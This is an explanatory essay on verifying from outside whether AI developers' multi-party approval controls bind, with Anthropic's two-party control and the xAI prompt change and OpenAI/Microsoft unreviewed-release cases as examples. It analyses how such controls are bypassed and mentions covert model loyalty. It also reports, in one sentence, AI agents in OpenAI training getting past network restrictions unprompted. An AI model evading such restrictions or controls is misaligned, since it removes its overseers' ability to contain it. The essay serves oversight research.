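# Verifying from outside that an AI developer's multi-party controls bind

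## What it means for an approval rule to bind

An approval rule allows an act only if several named people agree to it. Banks have such rules for large transfers, and armed forces have them for nuclear weapons. Companies that develop advanced AI models say they have them too, for acts such as copying a model, starting a large training run or releasing a model to customers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its version two-party authorization. Outsiders have little evidence for judging such statements, because the company wrote the rule, employs the people who apply it and usually controls the computers on which it operates. A regulator, a board of directors or a member of the public may therefore want to know whether the rule is real and whether the company's own leaders could bypass it.

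### What the rules protect

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which thousands of specialised chips process enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting the weights little by little until the model performs well. A training run is one complete pass through this process, from start to finish. Deployment means putting the finished model to use, whether for customers over the internet or for the company's own staff and software.

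Making a model costs far more than using one. In a study of how to protect weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) estimated that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, and cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a copy cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Someone who has the weights needs only some chips and knowledge of the model's architecture to run it, and RAND thought a thief might infer the architecture from the weights. The developer's restrictions then offer little protection, because many of them are in the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary who obtained the weights could remove those restrictions and redistribute an unconstrained version. Nobody can recall a copy once it is out,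 and RAND knew of at least one leading model that had already leaked.

Many insiders have access to a model's weights without breaking in, because training takes the work of many teams, as the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes. Its first remedy is "least privilege", which means giving access only to those who need it, and only for as long as they need it. This reduces the number of people with access but does not restrain those who still have it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists among the insider threats the large-scale misuse of a company's internal models without any of the developer's safeguards.

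Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, study secret tampering with models, including training that makes a model covertly loyal to one person. They think hostile states are the most likely culprits and insiders only moderately likely ones, but they single out executives, who often have authority to override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review. An approval rule that stops a junior engineer but not the chief executive does not reduce the risk of tampering from the top.

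### The k-of-n rule

An approval rule, or multi-party control, has the general form k of n. A company names n approvers, and the act may go ahead once at least k of them have approved it. In the simplest case, k is two. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists this case as dual authorization, or two-person control, under which a command executes only after two authorised people have approved it.

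Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out the design principle that a lock needing two keys is sturdier than a lock needing one, because a single lost key or dishonest keyholder is not enough to open it. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a survey of such maxims, illustrates it with a drawer for launch codes that has separate padlocks. The principle assumes that malicious collusion between two or more insiders is much less likely than misconduct by one person, as the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a guideline for state agencies, states. NIST accepts this assumption with reservations. It advises organisations to consider rotating approval duties to make collusion harder, and to weigh the danger of waiting for a second person when public safety needs an immediate response.

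An approval rule binds if nobody, including the chief executive and the system administrators, can perform the act it covers without the required approvals. A bypass is any way to perform the act without those approvals. The verifier is the outsider who wants to confirm that no bypass exists.

### Five parts of the claim

A company that says its approval rule binds is making five claims, about enforcement, coverage, independence, control of changes and continuity. Good evidence for one claim can provide no support for another.

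*Enforcement* separates a control from a policy. Suppose a staff handbook requires two signatures before anyone copies the model weights. The signatures are recorded in a ticketing system, but the storage server accepts any command from an engineer with the right password. An engineer willing to break the rule can then copy the weights without the signatures. NIST's catalogue distinguishes deciding on a request from enforcing that decision, and notes that different parts of a system may handle the two. For the rule to bind, the server must check for both signatures and block the copy if either is missing.

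*Coverage* means that the check applies to every route to the act and every copy of the weights. There are more copies than an outsider might guess, because each cluster that serves the model to users needs one, developers routinely save snapshots during training, and there are also backups and variants. A rule's wording can also leave gaps. A rule on releases does not cover use inside the company, and a rule on training runs above a certain size does not cover a run split into smaller pieces. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, some of which had already made it inevitable. The actor also doesn't have to be a person. The same paper reports that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got past network restrictions with no human directing the individual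 steps.

No approval rule covers everything of value. In a 2026 follow-up to its study of weights, RAND notes that a company can centralise weights on secured servers, but insights into how to build a model also exist in documents, conversations and people's heads.

*Independence* means that the approvers can really refuse. Suppose two approvers each wrongly pass a bad request 10% of the time. If they judge separately, 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of bad requests get through. If the second always follows the first, 10% get through, the same as with one approver. In general, the share that gets through is the first approver's error rate multiplied by the chance that the second passes a bad request the first has passed. If the second copies the first approver half the time and judges separately otherwise, the share is 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 5.5%, more than five times the rate for separate judgement.

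A long list of approvers can weaken a rule in a similar way. Suppose a company names five people who each approve 10% of bad requests, requires any two of them, and lets the applicant go from one to the next until two have agreed. Even if all five judge independently, at least two will approve a bad request about 8% of the time, which is hardly better than a single approver. Requiring three of the five brings the figure below 1%.

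These rates are for honest mistakes, and pressure is worse because it acts on everyone at once. When the request comes from a chief executive who sets both approvers' pay, their errors are correlated. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going through to challenge it beforehand. Their model is the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull to stop the factory without being punished. A verifier who sees only signatures cannot distinguish an independent pair of approvers from an obedient one, but the two pairs differ in how often they refuse. In the example, an independent second approver rejects nine in ten of the bad requests that slipped past the first, while a follower rejects none. A record with no disagreements is therefore a warning sign, although it may also mean that nobody made a bad request.

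*Control of changes* concerns who can alter the rule itself. A company may require three approvals out of five for copying the weights. If one administrator can edit the list of approvers, lower the number required, or reset colleagues' credentials and sign in their names, one person's approval is enough in practice. A change to the rule therefore needs at least as many approvals as the action the rule governs. NIST's catalogue describes a strict form of access control under which ordinary users cannot change the access rules. Its text on separation of duties, available in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, adds that the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit functions, since they could then grant access and alter the record of it.

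Whether an approval rule binds also depends on its emergency override, a deliberate exception that lets fewer people act when speed matters. NIST allows such an override if the organisation fixes in advance who may use it and under which conditions, and if every use leaves an audit record. Given what Banerjee and Aarne report about executives' override powers, a verifier worried about the leadership should probably check the override first.

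*Continuity* means that the rule holds between checks as well as during them. This matters more for acts that can be finished between checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers computing that uses thousands of AI chips for multiple months, and an inspector who comes every few weeks has a fair chance of catching a training run of that size in progress. But copying a two-terabyte file over a link of 10 gigabits a second takes about 27 minutes. A company that switched off the control for an hour could make a permanent copy and still pass the inspections before and after.

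Security engineers have a long-standing ideal for the technical side of an approval rule, the reference monitor. NIST defines it as a mechanism that is tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for complete analysis and testing. A company that built one would have made substantial progress towards enforcement, coverage and control of changes, at least on the machines where it ran. The monitor would not make approvers independent, because software cannot distinguish a considered approval from an obedient one. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same distinction between technical control, which is whether anyone can stop a system, and institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it.

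### Why outsiders find the claim hard to check

An auditor who doubts a company's cash balance can write to its bank, but usually no outside party can confirm that an AI developer followed its approval rule. The developer runs the machines, pays the approvers and writes the records, and nobody else tracks who copied which file inside the company, except perhaps a cloud provider from which it rents computers. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues treat a similar problem between states. They look for methods that would work even on a prover (the party making the claim) who complies only where it might otherwise be caught. Approval rules call for the same standard, even though most developers may well be more honest than that, because a check that works only on honest companies adds little to their word.

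To claim that an approval rule binds is also to claim that no bypass exists. Harack and colleagues point out that this kind of negative claim is much harder to prove than a positive one. A state can show that it has some AI capability by demonstrating it, but it will struggle to show that it lacks one, or that no team anywhere is doing a certain kind of work. Similarly, a developer can produce a thousand properly approved requests without giving any evidence about whether a copy left without approval. Sampling provides only limited assurance. If an auditor picks 59 routes at random from a complete list and finds all of them closed, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the routes are open. But a thief needs only one open route, and a route that somebody has hidden will not be on the list.

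Arms inspectors have faced this difficulty for decades, and Harack and colleagues describe their methods. Inspectors have the prover declare its sites, objects and activities, which gives them concrete statements to test. At the same time, they search for omissions and inconsistencies. Where a necessary input is finite, such as computing power, they account for as much of it as they can, so that little remains for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues divide the task similarly, into verifying that declared uses of computing comply with the rules and verifying that there are no undeclared uses. For a single company, the first task means reading approvals and testing the system that enforces them. The second means searching for forgotten copies and unlisted chips, which is much harder. Certainty is impossible in any case. Harack and colleagues quote George Shultz, the US Secretary of State,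 who testified on a missile treaty in 1988 that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but supported the treaty because its successive layers of procedures were good enough.

Transparency can also weaken security. An inspector who counts warheads at a military base learns where the base is vulnerable. A developer can similarly object that a file naming the approvers, locating every copy of the weights and explaining how to trigger the emergency override would greatly help a thief. The worry is reasonable, and RUSI (2026), a London defence and security institute, has drawn up a matrix of the risks of different kinds of access for outside evaluators. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also concentrate information and power. Where a verification mechanism doubles as a means of enforcement, they suggest requiring several parties to approve its use, which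 amounts to an approval rule for the verifiers.

But companies can overstate this argument. A principle that Cryptosmith's survey traces back to the nineteenth century holds that a sound system stays secure even when the enemy knows its design, so long as the keys stay secret. On that view, a developer can publish how its approval system works, how many approvals each act needs and what it takes to change the rule, while keeping names, locations and keys secret. If publishing the design would open a bypass, the system was already weak. Harack and colleagues add that how severe the trade-off is depends on how much irrelevant information is revealed along with the relevant. A method that revealed only compliance might involve no trade-off, and much of the technical work on verification is an attempt to get close to that.

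### Terms for the evidence

A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from a file, and changing any bit of the file changes the fingerprint. Banerjee and Aarne propose using hashes to check periodically that the model a company serves is the one it approved. They note that this is much harder during training, when the weights keep changing and so there is no stable fingerprint to compare.

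A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. A valid signature on an approval shows that someone used the approver's key, but not whether the approver read the request.

A log is a running record of events, such as requests, approvals and copies. It is tamper-evident if a reader can detect that someone has deleted or altered an entry, but this property does not help the reader detect events that were never logged.

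Remote attestation is a report, signed by a chip, that lets a distant party check which code the chip has loaded. It can help show that a machine's approval software is the version an outsider has examined.

In an audit, someone other than the people responsible gathers evidence, compares it with a stated standard and gives an opinion. Audits vary widely in how much confidence they justify, and a January 2026 proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels to grade that confidence.

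### What a board, a regulator and the public can ask for

A board of directors has authority over the executives and, in principle, access to all the company's information. It can ask for the full list of approvers, the location of every copy of the weights and a report of each emergency override. It can also ask for a demonstration in which an administrator tries to copy a protected file with one approval too few while a director or an outside expert watches. And it can insist that nobody changes the rule without its knowledge. But most of what the board knows comes from the managers it oversees, one of whom often sits on the board. A board worried about its chief executive therefore needs evidence from someone who does not report to that person.

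If the law gives it the power, a regulator can compel documents, question staff in private, appoint its own auditor and compare one developer with another. It can also keep what it learns confidential, which eases the trade-off between outside scrutiny and security. Rosenbacke and colleagues build their scheme on this difference between a regulator and the public. An outside supervisor reads the complete record of each consequential decision, including the names of those who objected, while the public reads a summary of who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened.

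The public can inspect nothing directly, but it can insist on answers specific enough for someone to contradict later. Rosenbacke and colleagues set a standard for such answers that transfers easily to approval rules. A company must name a person who owns the decision, give the date from which the arrangement applies, and include a number that somebody else could measure. It must also report a stop that people have used or tested under independent observation, or say that there has been none. For the number, the researchers prefer a count of decisions changed after a challenge to a count of decisions halted. They call an untested power to stop "a claim, not a fact", and would rather read a company's admission that it has not yet stopped anything than a description of its process.

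## What developers publish about their own controls

An outsider checking an approval rule usually has to start with what the developer has published about it. Several large developers publish a safety framework, which names the dangers the company watches for and the safeguards it intends to apply. Anthropic issued the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the policy's third version. California, New York and the European Union have since adopted rules that call for such documents.

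AI companies have published little about how they protect model weights. Starting in 2023, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to invest in safeguards against cyberattacks and insider threats to unreleased weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a rubric based on the eight commitments to grade each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score for weight security was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, although the average across all eight commitments was just over half. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret controls would also score zero. A company can also earn a high score by describing in detail a rule that its staff ignore.

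### Two-party control at Anthropic

Anthropic has described its rule for approving access to model weights several times since 2024, so an outsider can compare the versions. In October 2024, it said in a non-binding plan, kept on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), that it would use multi-party authorization to remove standing, high-privilege access to weights. In May 2025, it reported that the system was in place. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections. These safeguards include more than 100 new security controls, one of which is two-party control.

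An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key and explain the reason. A second party must then approve the request on the spot. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. Anthropic says that the system "automates" this requirement, which suggests that software enforces it, rather than written policy alone. That is a claim of enforcement, with k equal to two. But in the report, Anthropic does not say who may act as the second party, whether the employee can choose that person, how often second parties refuse, or what system administrators can do without asking anyone.

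Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold weights, which would slow a thief even if the approvals failed. The limits rely on the files being large. At a hundredth of the speed in the earlier example, copying two terabytes would take almost two days instead of 27 minutes, which gives a monitoring team time to notice. In May 2025 the company called these limits preliminary and expected to tighten them. They also help against insiders who can't raise the limits themselves.

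In the May 2025 report, Anthropic also lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its planned improvements. Some of the controls therefore had bypasses when the company announced them. Anthropic does not say which ones, and the bypasses may have had nothing to do with weights. But the admission matters more to a verifier than the list of controls, because a single bypass of the approval rule for weights would stop that rule from binding.

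Later descriptions are shorter. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the first in a series assessing the dangers of its models, describes the control in one sentence, which says that a second employee must approve requests for access to weights and other sensitive resources. A footnote adds that the company has removed some content for public safety. The report lists ten security controls, and only this one has such a note. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog ai.rud.is, the August report again lists ten controls and redacts caveats on six without identifying which six. The hidden text may be harmless technical detail or an exception for administrators who need no approval. The public cannot tell which, but outsiders with special access can see more, as the evaluation group METR did when it reviewed another part of the August report.

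### The insiders whom the standard leaves out

The ASL-3 security standard, which Anthropic quotes in full in the May 2025 report, aims to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it covers include criminal hackers, corporate spies and internal employees. Among insiders, it covers only those a footnote defines as "basic", who have no persistent or temporary access to the systems that process weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have persistent access to those systems or can request temporary access. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill, so a junior engineer who can request temporary access counts as sophisticated.

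Two-party control governs employees who request access to weights, and everyone entitled to request access is by definition a sophisticated insider. Because the standard excludes sophisticated insiders, it provides no assurance that the rule would hold against anyone subject to it. Anthropic does say that the rule makes an attacker who takes over one employee's account less likely to expose the weights through that account alone. The rule may also stop or deter a dishonest employee in practice, but the company does not claim that it would. A chief executive who can request access is also excluded. One who cannot is nominally a basic insider, but would become a sophisticated insider if granted the right to request access.

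Until 14 May 2025, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion in the same month it put the standard into effect for Claude Opus 4, and described the change as a minor revision to a footnote. Claude Opus 4 was the first model released under ASL-3, so the earlier, broader commitment never applied to a released model. An outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic had reconsidered the threat or had found that it could not meet its own standard in time.

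Anthropic's reason, stated in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that the standard is mainly a defence against people with basic technical training who want help making weapons of mass destruction. The danger comes from large numbers of users getting an unguarded model, and the company thought this more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats a model's restrictions, than through theft. The few employees capable of stealing the weights would not change the risk much. This argument is reasonable for that danger, but it does not apply to a leader who wants a secret copy or a model with hidden loyalties, because one person with access is enough to create either.

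In 2025 Anthropic had said that it did not need protection against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. By February 2026 its reason for excluding them had changed, and it wrote that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The second statement, that it lacks this protection, is compatible with the first but much more useful to a verifier. According to ai.rud.is, the August report keeps the exclusion and adds that no leading AI developer meets the higher bar. Anthropic had said in its public summary of the 2025 measures that it would keep improving its defences against "more sophisticated insider threats", but it is unclear when it will meet that bar. For now, a board or regulator knows from Anthropic itself that it does not claim its approval rule would stop a determined insider with access.

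In its current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, Anthropic addresses developers whose AI can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams. It writes that they should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access could not use their models to cause a catastrophe. This will probably require controls or monitoring that restrict everyone "up to and including the company's CEO" and its most privileged technical staff. However, the policy lists this among its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own.

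The company's plan for the same stage is to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. A log can show that an executive copied a file, but it does not prevent the copying, and someone must be willing and able to act on the evidence.

### Who approves training and release

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether any development or deployment that depends on it may go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. Both officers must approve, but the second is an employee of the company the first runs, so the rule gives a verifier little evidence of independence, even if the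 current officeholders often disagree.

The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks. The policy does not specify who judges whether a decision meets that condition, and it does not describe a technical lock that would stop a training run or release that lacked an approval. Under the first section's distinction, the approval of training and release is a policy, whereas Anthropic presents two-party control over weights as a control. Internal use gets an even lighter check, since Anthropic promises to discuss its decision afterwards if it starts using a model internally between two risk reports.

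Changing the policy requires wider agreement than a release does. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them in consultation with the trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text with a record of the differences. This is good evidence about who controls the written rule, but not about who controls the settings of the software that enforces two-party control. In the policy, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as the existing ones but warns that "specifics may change", and it does not specify who can edit the list of approvers. In its 2025 report, Anthropic said that it required cryptographic signatures on all changes to the code for its security systems and additional reviews for some. It also used Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. An outsider would want to know which changes count as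 routine and who decides.

Staff may be the first to notice if leaders bypass these rules. Under the policy, they can report suspected breaches anonymously, and a board member will be among the recipients of any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy has no such commitment for reports about the chief executive.

### The dispute over cloud providers

An approval rule has to cover every copy of the weights, and many copies of Claude are in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic says that such partners must have equivalent protections, including defences against insiders and approval controls for deploying models. But each partner's own employees run those controls, and its managers can give them orders.

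In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, used this point to argue that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy. The standard promises protection against corporate espionage teams. If a senior executive at one of the three cloud companies ordered such a team to take the weights, he argued, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could alter the access logs, or send a new copy of the model to a machine other than the one Anthropic expected. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. He did not call this reckless, and put the chance that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth attempting within a year at about 6%.

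Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including cloud ones, and had made no exceptions. According to Habryka, Clinton later added by email that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, also said the scenario was outside the policy's scope, and cited a US government definition of insider threats that is not limited to a company's employees. He doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners.

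Habryka objected that almost no reader would take "insider" to include another company's executives, and estimated that counting everyone with access to the relevant machines would raise the number of sophisticated insiders from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky answered that few people at the partners had *authorized* access to the weights. But the footnote refers to access to *systems that process* weights, a much larger category. Karnofsky then said he had meant authorized access, and that even after asking around he was not sure why the footnote was worded that way. On his reading, a data-centre technician who can touch the machine but has no authorization falls within the standard. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic was well protected against such people, but noted that this was not his decision and that he did not know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners.

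The two sides also disagreed about the engineering, with one commenter arguing that physical access to servers gives an attacker less than Habryka supposed. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee, however senior, can reach customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group examined the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need to resist such attackers, which he took as a sign that data centres did not yet have it. Neither side could settle the matter in public, because Clinton would not discuss specific partnerships.

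The exchange showed that outsiders could not work out from the published standard whom it covered, and that a senior employee was unsure about its wording. Habryka did not show that anyone could take the weights. An auditor would have to settle whom the standard covers before testing anything, because if a cloud technician copied the weights in a test, that would be a failure on one reading and irrelevant on another. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer language in the next version. Three months later, in the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights.

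### How a self-report can be wrong without being dishonest

Even if a company's description of its controls is accurate when published, it can become outdated. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its current policy says it will keep its practices in line with each report or record and disclose noteworthy deviations, generally in the next report. An outsider may therefore learn of a lapse months after it happened, and only if the company noticed it and considered it noteworthy.

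The August 2026 report gives an example, though it involves a content filter rather than an approval rule. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran all the traffic from its outside data-labelling contractors without the filters that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people took part in some 133 million exchanges. As ai.rud.is explains, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught, so the gap did not show up in the logs. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept, it found no evidence of worrying misuse.

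In February, while the filters were still off for these contractors, the company had rated the relevant risk "very low". It corrected that rating in August, and The Next Web noted in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that one safety report rarely corrects another. The company deserves credit for the correction. But the February rating misled readers even though the company apparently believed it, so an honest developer's word is not enough to establish continuity. An approval system with a similar setting that switched off both the check and the log would leave the same clean record.

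### What self-reports are good for

Despite these limits, published claims help a verifier. Habryka could accuse Anthropic of a specific breach only because the company had written down which attackers it meant to stop, and an auditor needs the same kind of written standard. A false statement about security can also expose a company to action by regulators and to claims from customers or investors who relied on it. Employees who use a two-party control system could also recognize a false description of it. Anthropic promises to share each unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

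Self-reports can also contain bad news that no law required the developer to disclose. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 report, Zvi Mowshowitz admits having been wrong to doubt the series at first, because Anthropic disclosed several alarming things it could have kept to itself. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for this, assuming it is not "silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of a self-report cannot check that assumption, because the company chooses what to include. A long list of admitted faults can also make readers less inclined to ask about missing ones.

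There is also no agreed test for "highly protected against most attackers", so almost no event short of a public theft could prove the claim false. The third version of Anthropic's policy is even less specific, replacing lists of required safeguards with a duty to make a strong argument that risks are under control. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company both makes the argument and judges it. Anthropic defends the change by saying that detailed lists written years in advance turned out to be too rigid, and the confusion over the insider footnote gives that some support. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model past the research-automation threshold and is heavily redacted, or when the trust asks for it. A third party also reviews each year whether the company followed its procedures, but it could confirm that the chief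 executive signed a form without checking whether the release could have gone ahead unsigned.

A company can also rewrite its own promises. In 2024 Anthropic volunteered that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The lapse was trivial, but the company's remedy was to extend the interval to six months in its new policy. A larger change followed in 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3 makes a commitment to delay depend largely on what competitors are doing. In a companion post, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, though he thanks the company for saying so in advance.

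Many of the security plans are now in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". The company also judges when it has met them. For example, on its *Previous goals* page, it marks a goal on testing its own safeguards as completed in October 2026, almost three months early.

A developer could publish figures that make its self-reports much easier to check without helping anyone steal its model weights. Anthropic already publishes one such figure. In May 2025, 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, against a target of 5 to 10%. An auditor with the staff list could check that in an afternoon. Comparable figures for two-party control would be the number of requests for access to weights in a given period, the number the second party refused, and the number of times anyone obtained access without a second party.

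## Known cases of approval rules that failed, and how they came to light

When an approval rule fails in public, outsiders can compare what a company claimed with what its people could do. Few such failures have been documented in AI, but digital finance has more because companies there have used k-of-n rules to guard money for years, and a thief who finds a bypass profits at once.

### An unreviewed change at xAI

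xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, makes the chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X. Grok works from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company writes, and changing a few lines of it can change the answers everyone gets. xAI had a code review process for such changes. In ordinary software practice this means that a colleague must check a change before it goes live, so it was presumably an approval rule with k equal to two. Before May 2025, outsiders had little way of knowing how the process worked.

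On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. One user who asked about a baseball player's salary got a lecture on the subject, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before posting an explanation, which VentureBeat reproduced. xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, and that the company's review process "was circumvented in this incident".

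Enforcement failed, since at least one person could change the live prompt without a review. xAI did not disclose that person's name or rank, so the public cannot tell whether they were a junior engineer or a senior executive. Engadget noted in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* that xAI also did not say what had happened to the staff involved. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). If both explanations are true, xAI still had not closed the bypass three months after the first incident.

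xAI promised further checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, a commitment that Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) also recorded. It began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and invited comments on every change. This gives outsiders a text to compare with Grok's behaviour, but they cannot see from GitHub which prompt xAI's servers have actually loaded. An unreviewed change to the live prompt need not appear in the published one.

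The promised checks were even harder to confirm. Two months after xAI promised them, members of Congress still had to ask the company which checks it had put in place after May. Their July 2025 letter about antisemitic output from Grok, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, also asked whether xAI had followed a different process when it updated Grok on 14 May.

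### The safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest partner, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft (2023) described the board in a statement dated 26 October 2023 (AGORA, 2023) for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The companies set up the board's processes in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment", and their teams prepared detailed records for each review. Microsoft wrote that the companies had put several models through the process, including OpenAI's GPT-4.

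By then, according to later testimony, Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 on the public in India through its search engine, Bing, without the safety board's approval. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* traced the public testing back to November 2022 and found that users had complained at the time, although almost nobody elsewhere noticed. Fortune (2023) reported that when one user in India talked of sharing screenshots of a disturbing exchange, the chatbot called the attempt futile. The users who saw the chatbot behave badly had no way to know whether a committee in the United States had approved it.

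Rosie Campbell, formerly of OpenAI's artificial general intelligence (AGI) readiness team, testified about the missing review in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Campbell was concerned about the precedent, because more powerful models would need safety processes that people followed reliably. Campbell did not think that the model itself had posed a huge risk.

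The Indian test suggests that the joint review was a policy and not a control, because Microsoft ran the servers and could evidently put the model in front of users before the safety board had evaluated it. Someone at Microsoft may also have thought that the rule did not cover a limited test, although the phrase "downstream deployment" seems to include one. In its passage on the safety board, Microsoft states that GPT-4 went through review, which may be true of the later launch, but does not mention the test. A reader who relied on that passage would not have learned of the breach.

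*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book extract by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell the company's directors about the unapproved test. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the approval records and learned that the safety board had approved only one.

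Toner's check took almost no effort. A real approval should leave a record, and a director can ask for it without understanding the model or the software. But the check depended on a director who was unwilling to accept the chief executive's word. Altman also had not told the directors in advance about the launch of ChatGPT, TechCrunch reports, so they could not have asked beforehand for the approvals behind it.

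Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, also checked a claimed exemption. In a deposition for the same trial, she said Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. Asked whether this was true, she answered no (Peters 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). She had asked the lawyer concerned, and testified that the lawyer's account did not match Altman's, according to a Reuters report quoted by the fact-checking site Lenz. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Hagey's extract, identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

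This episode concerns control of changes to a rule, since anyone who can declare that a rule does not apply to a particular model can switch it off for that model, whatever the written procedure requires. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, but Murati's evidence about the conversation does not establish that. Mowshowitz, who harshly criticizes the alleged lie, thinks skipping the joint review for this model was "not crazy".

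The witnesses had interests that could have affected their testimony. Musk owned a competing AI company and was seeking $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, to be paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. Murati also runs a competitor, but Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, which makes a simple grudge less likely. Musk lost the case, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reported, but it concerned OpenAI's change into a for-profit company, not whether the Indian test had been approved.

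OpenAI's public reply did not settle the matter either. In 2024, responding to Toner, the company cited an independent review of the directors' decision to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that the review found the decision was not based on concerns about product safety or security. This finding concerns the directors' motives, so the Indian test could still have gone ahead without approval, and the directors could have worried less about the model than about what Altman told them. Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, testified that they had little confidence in the information they received, although overseeing the company was their job.

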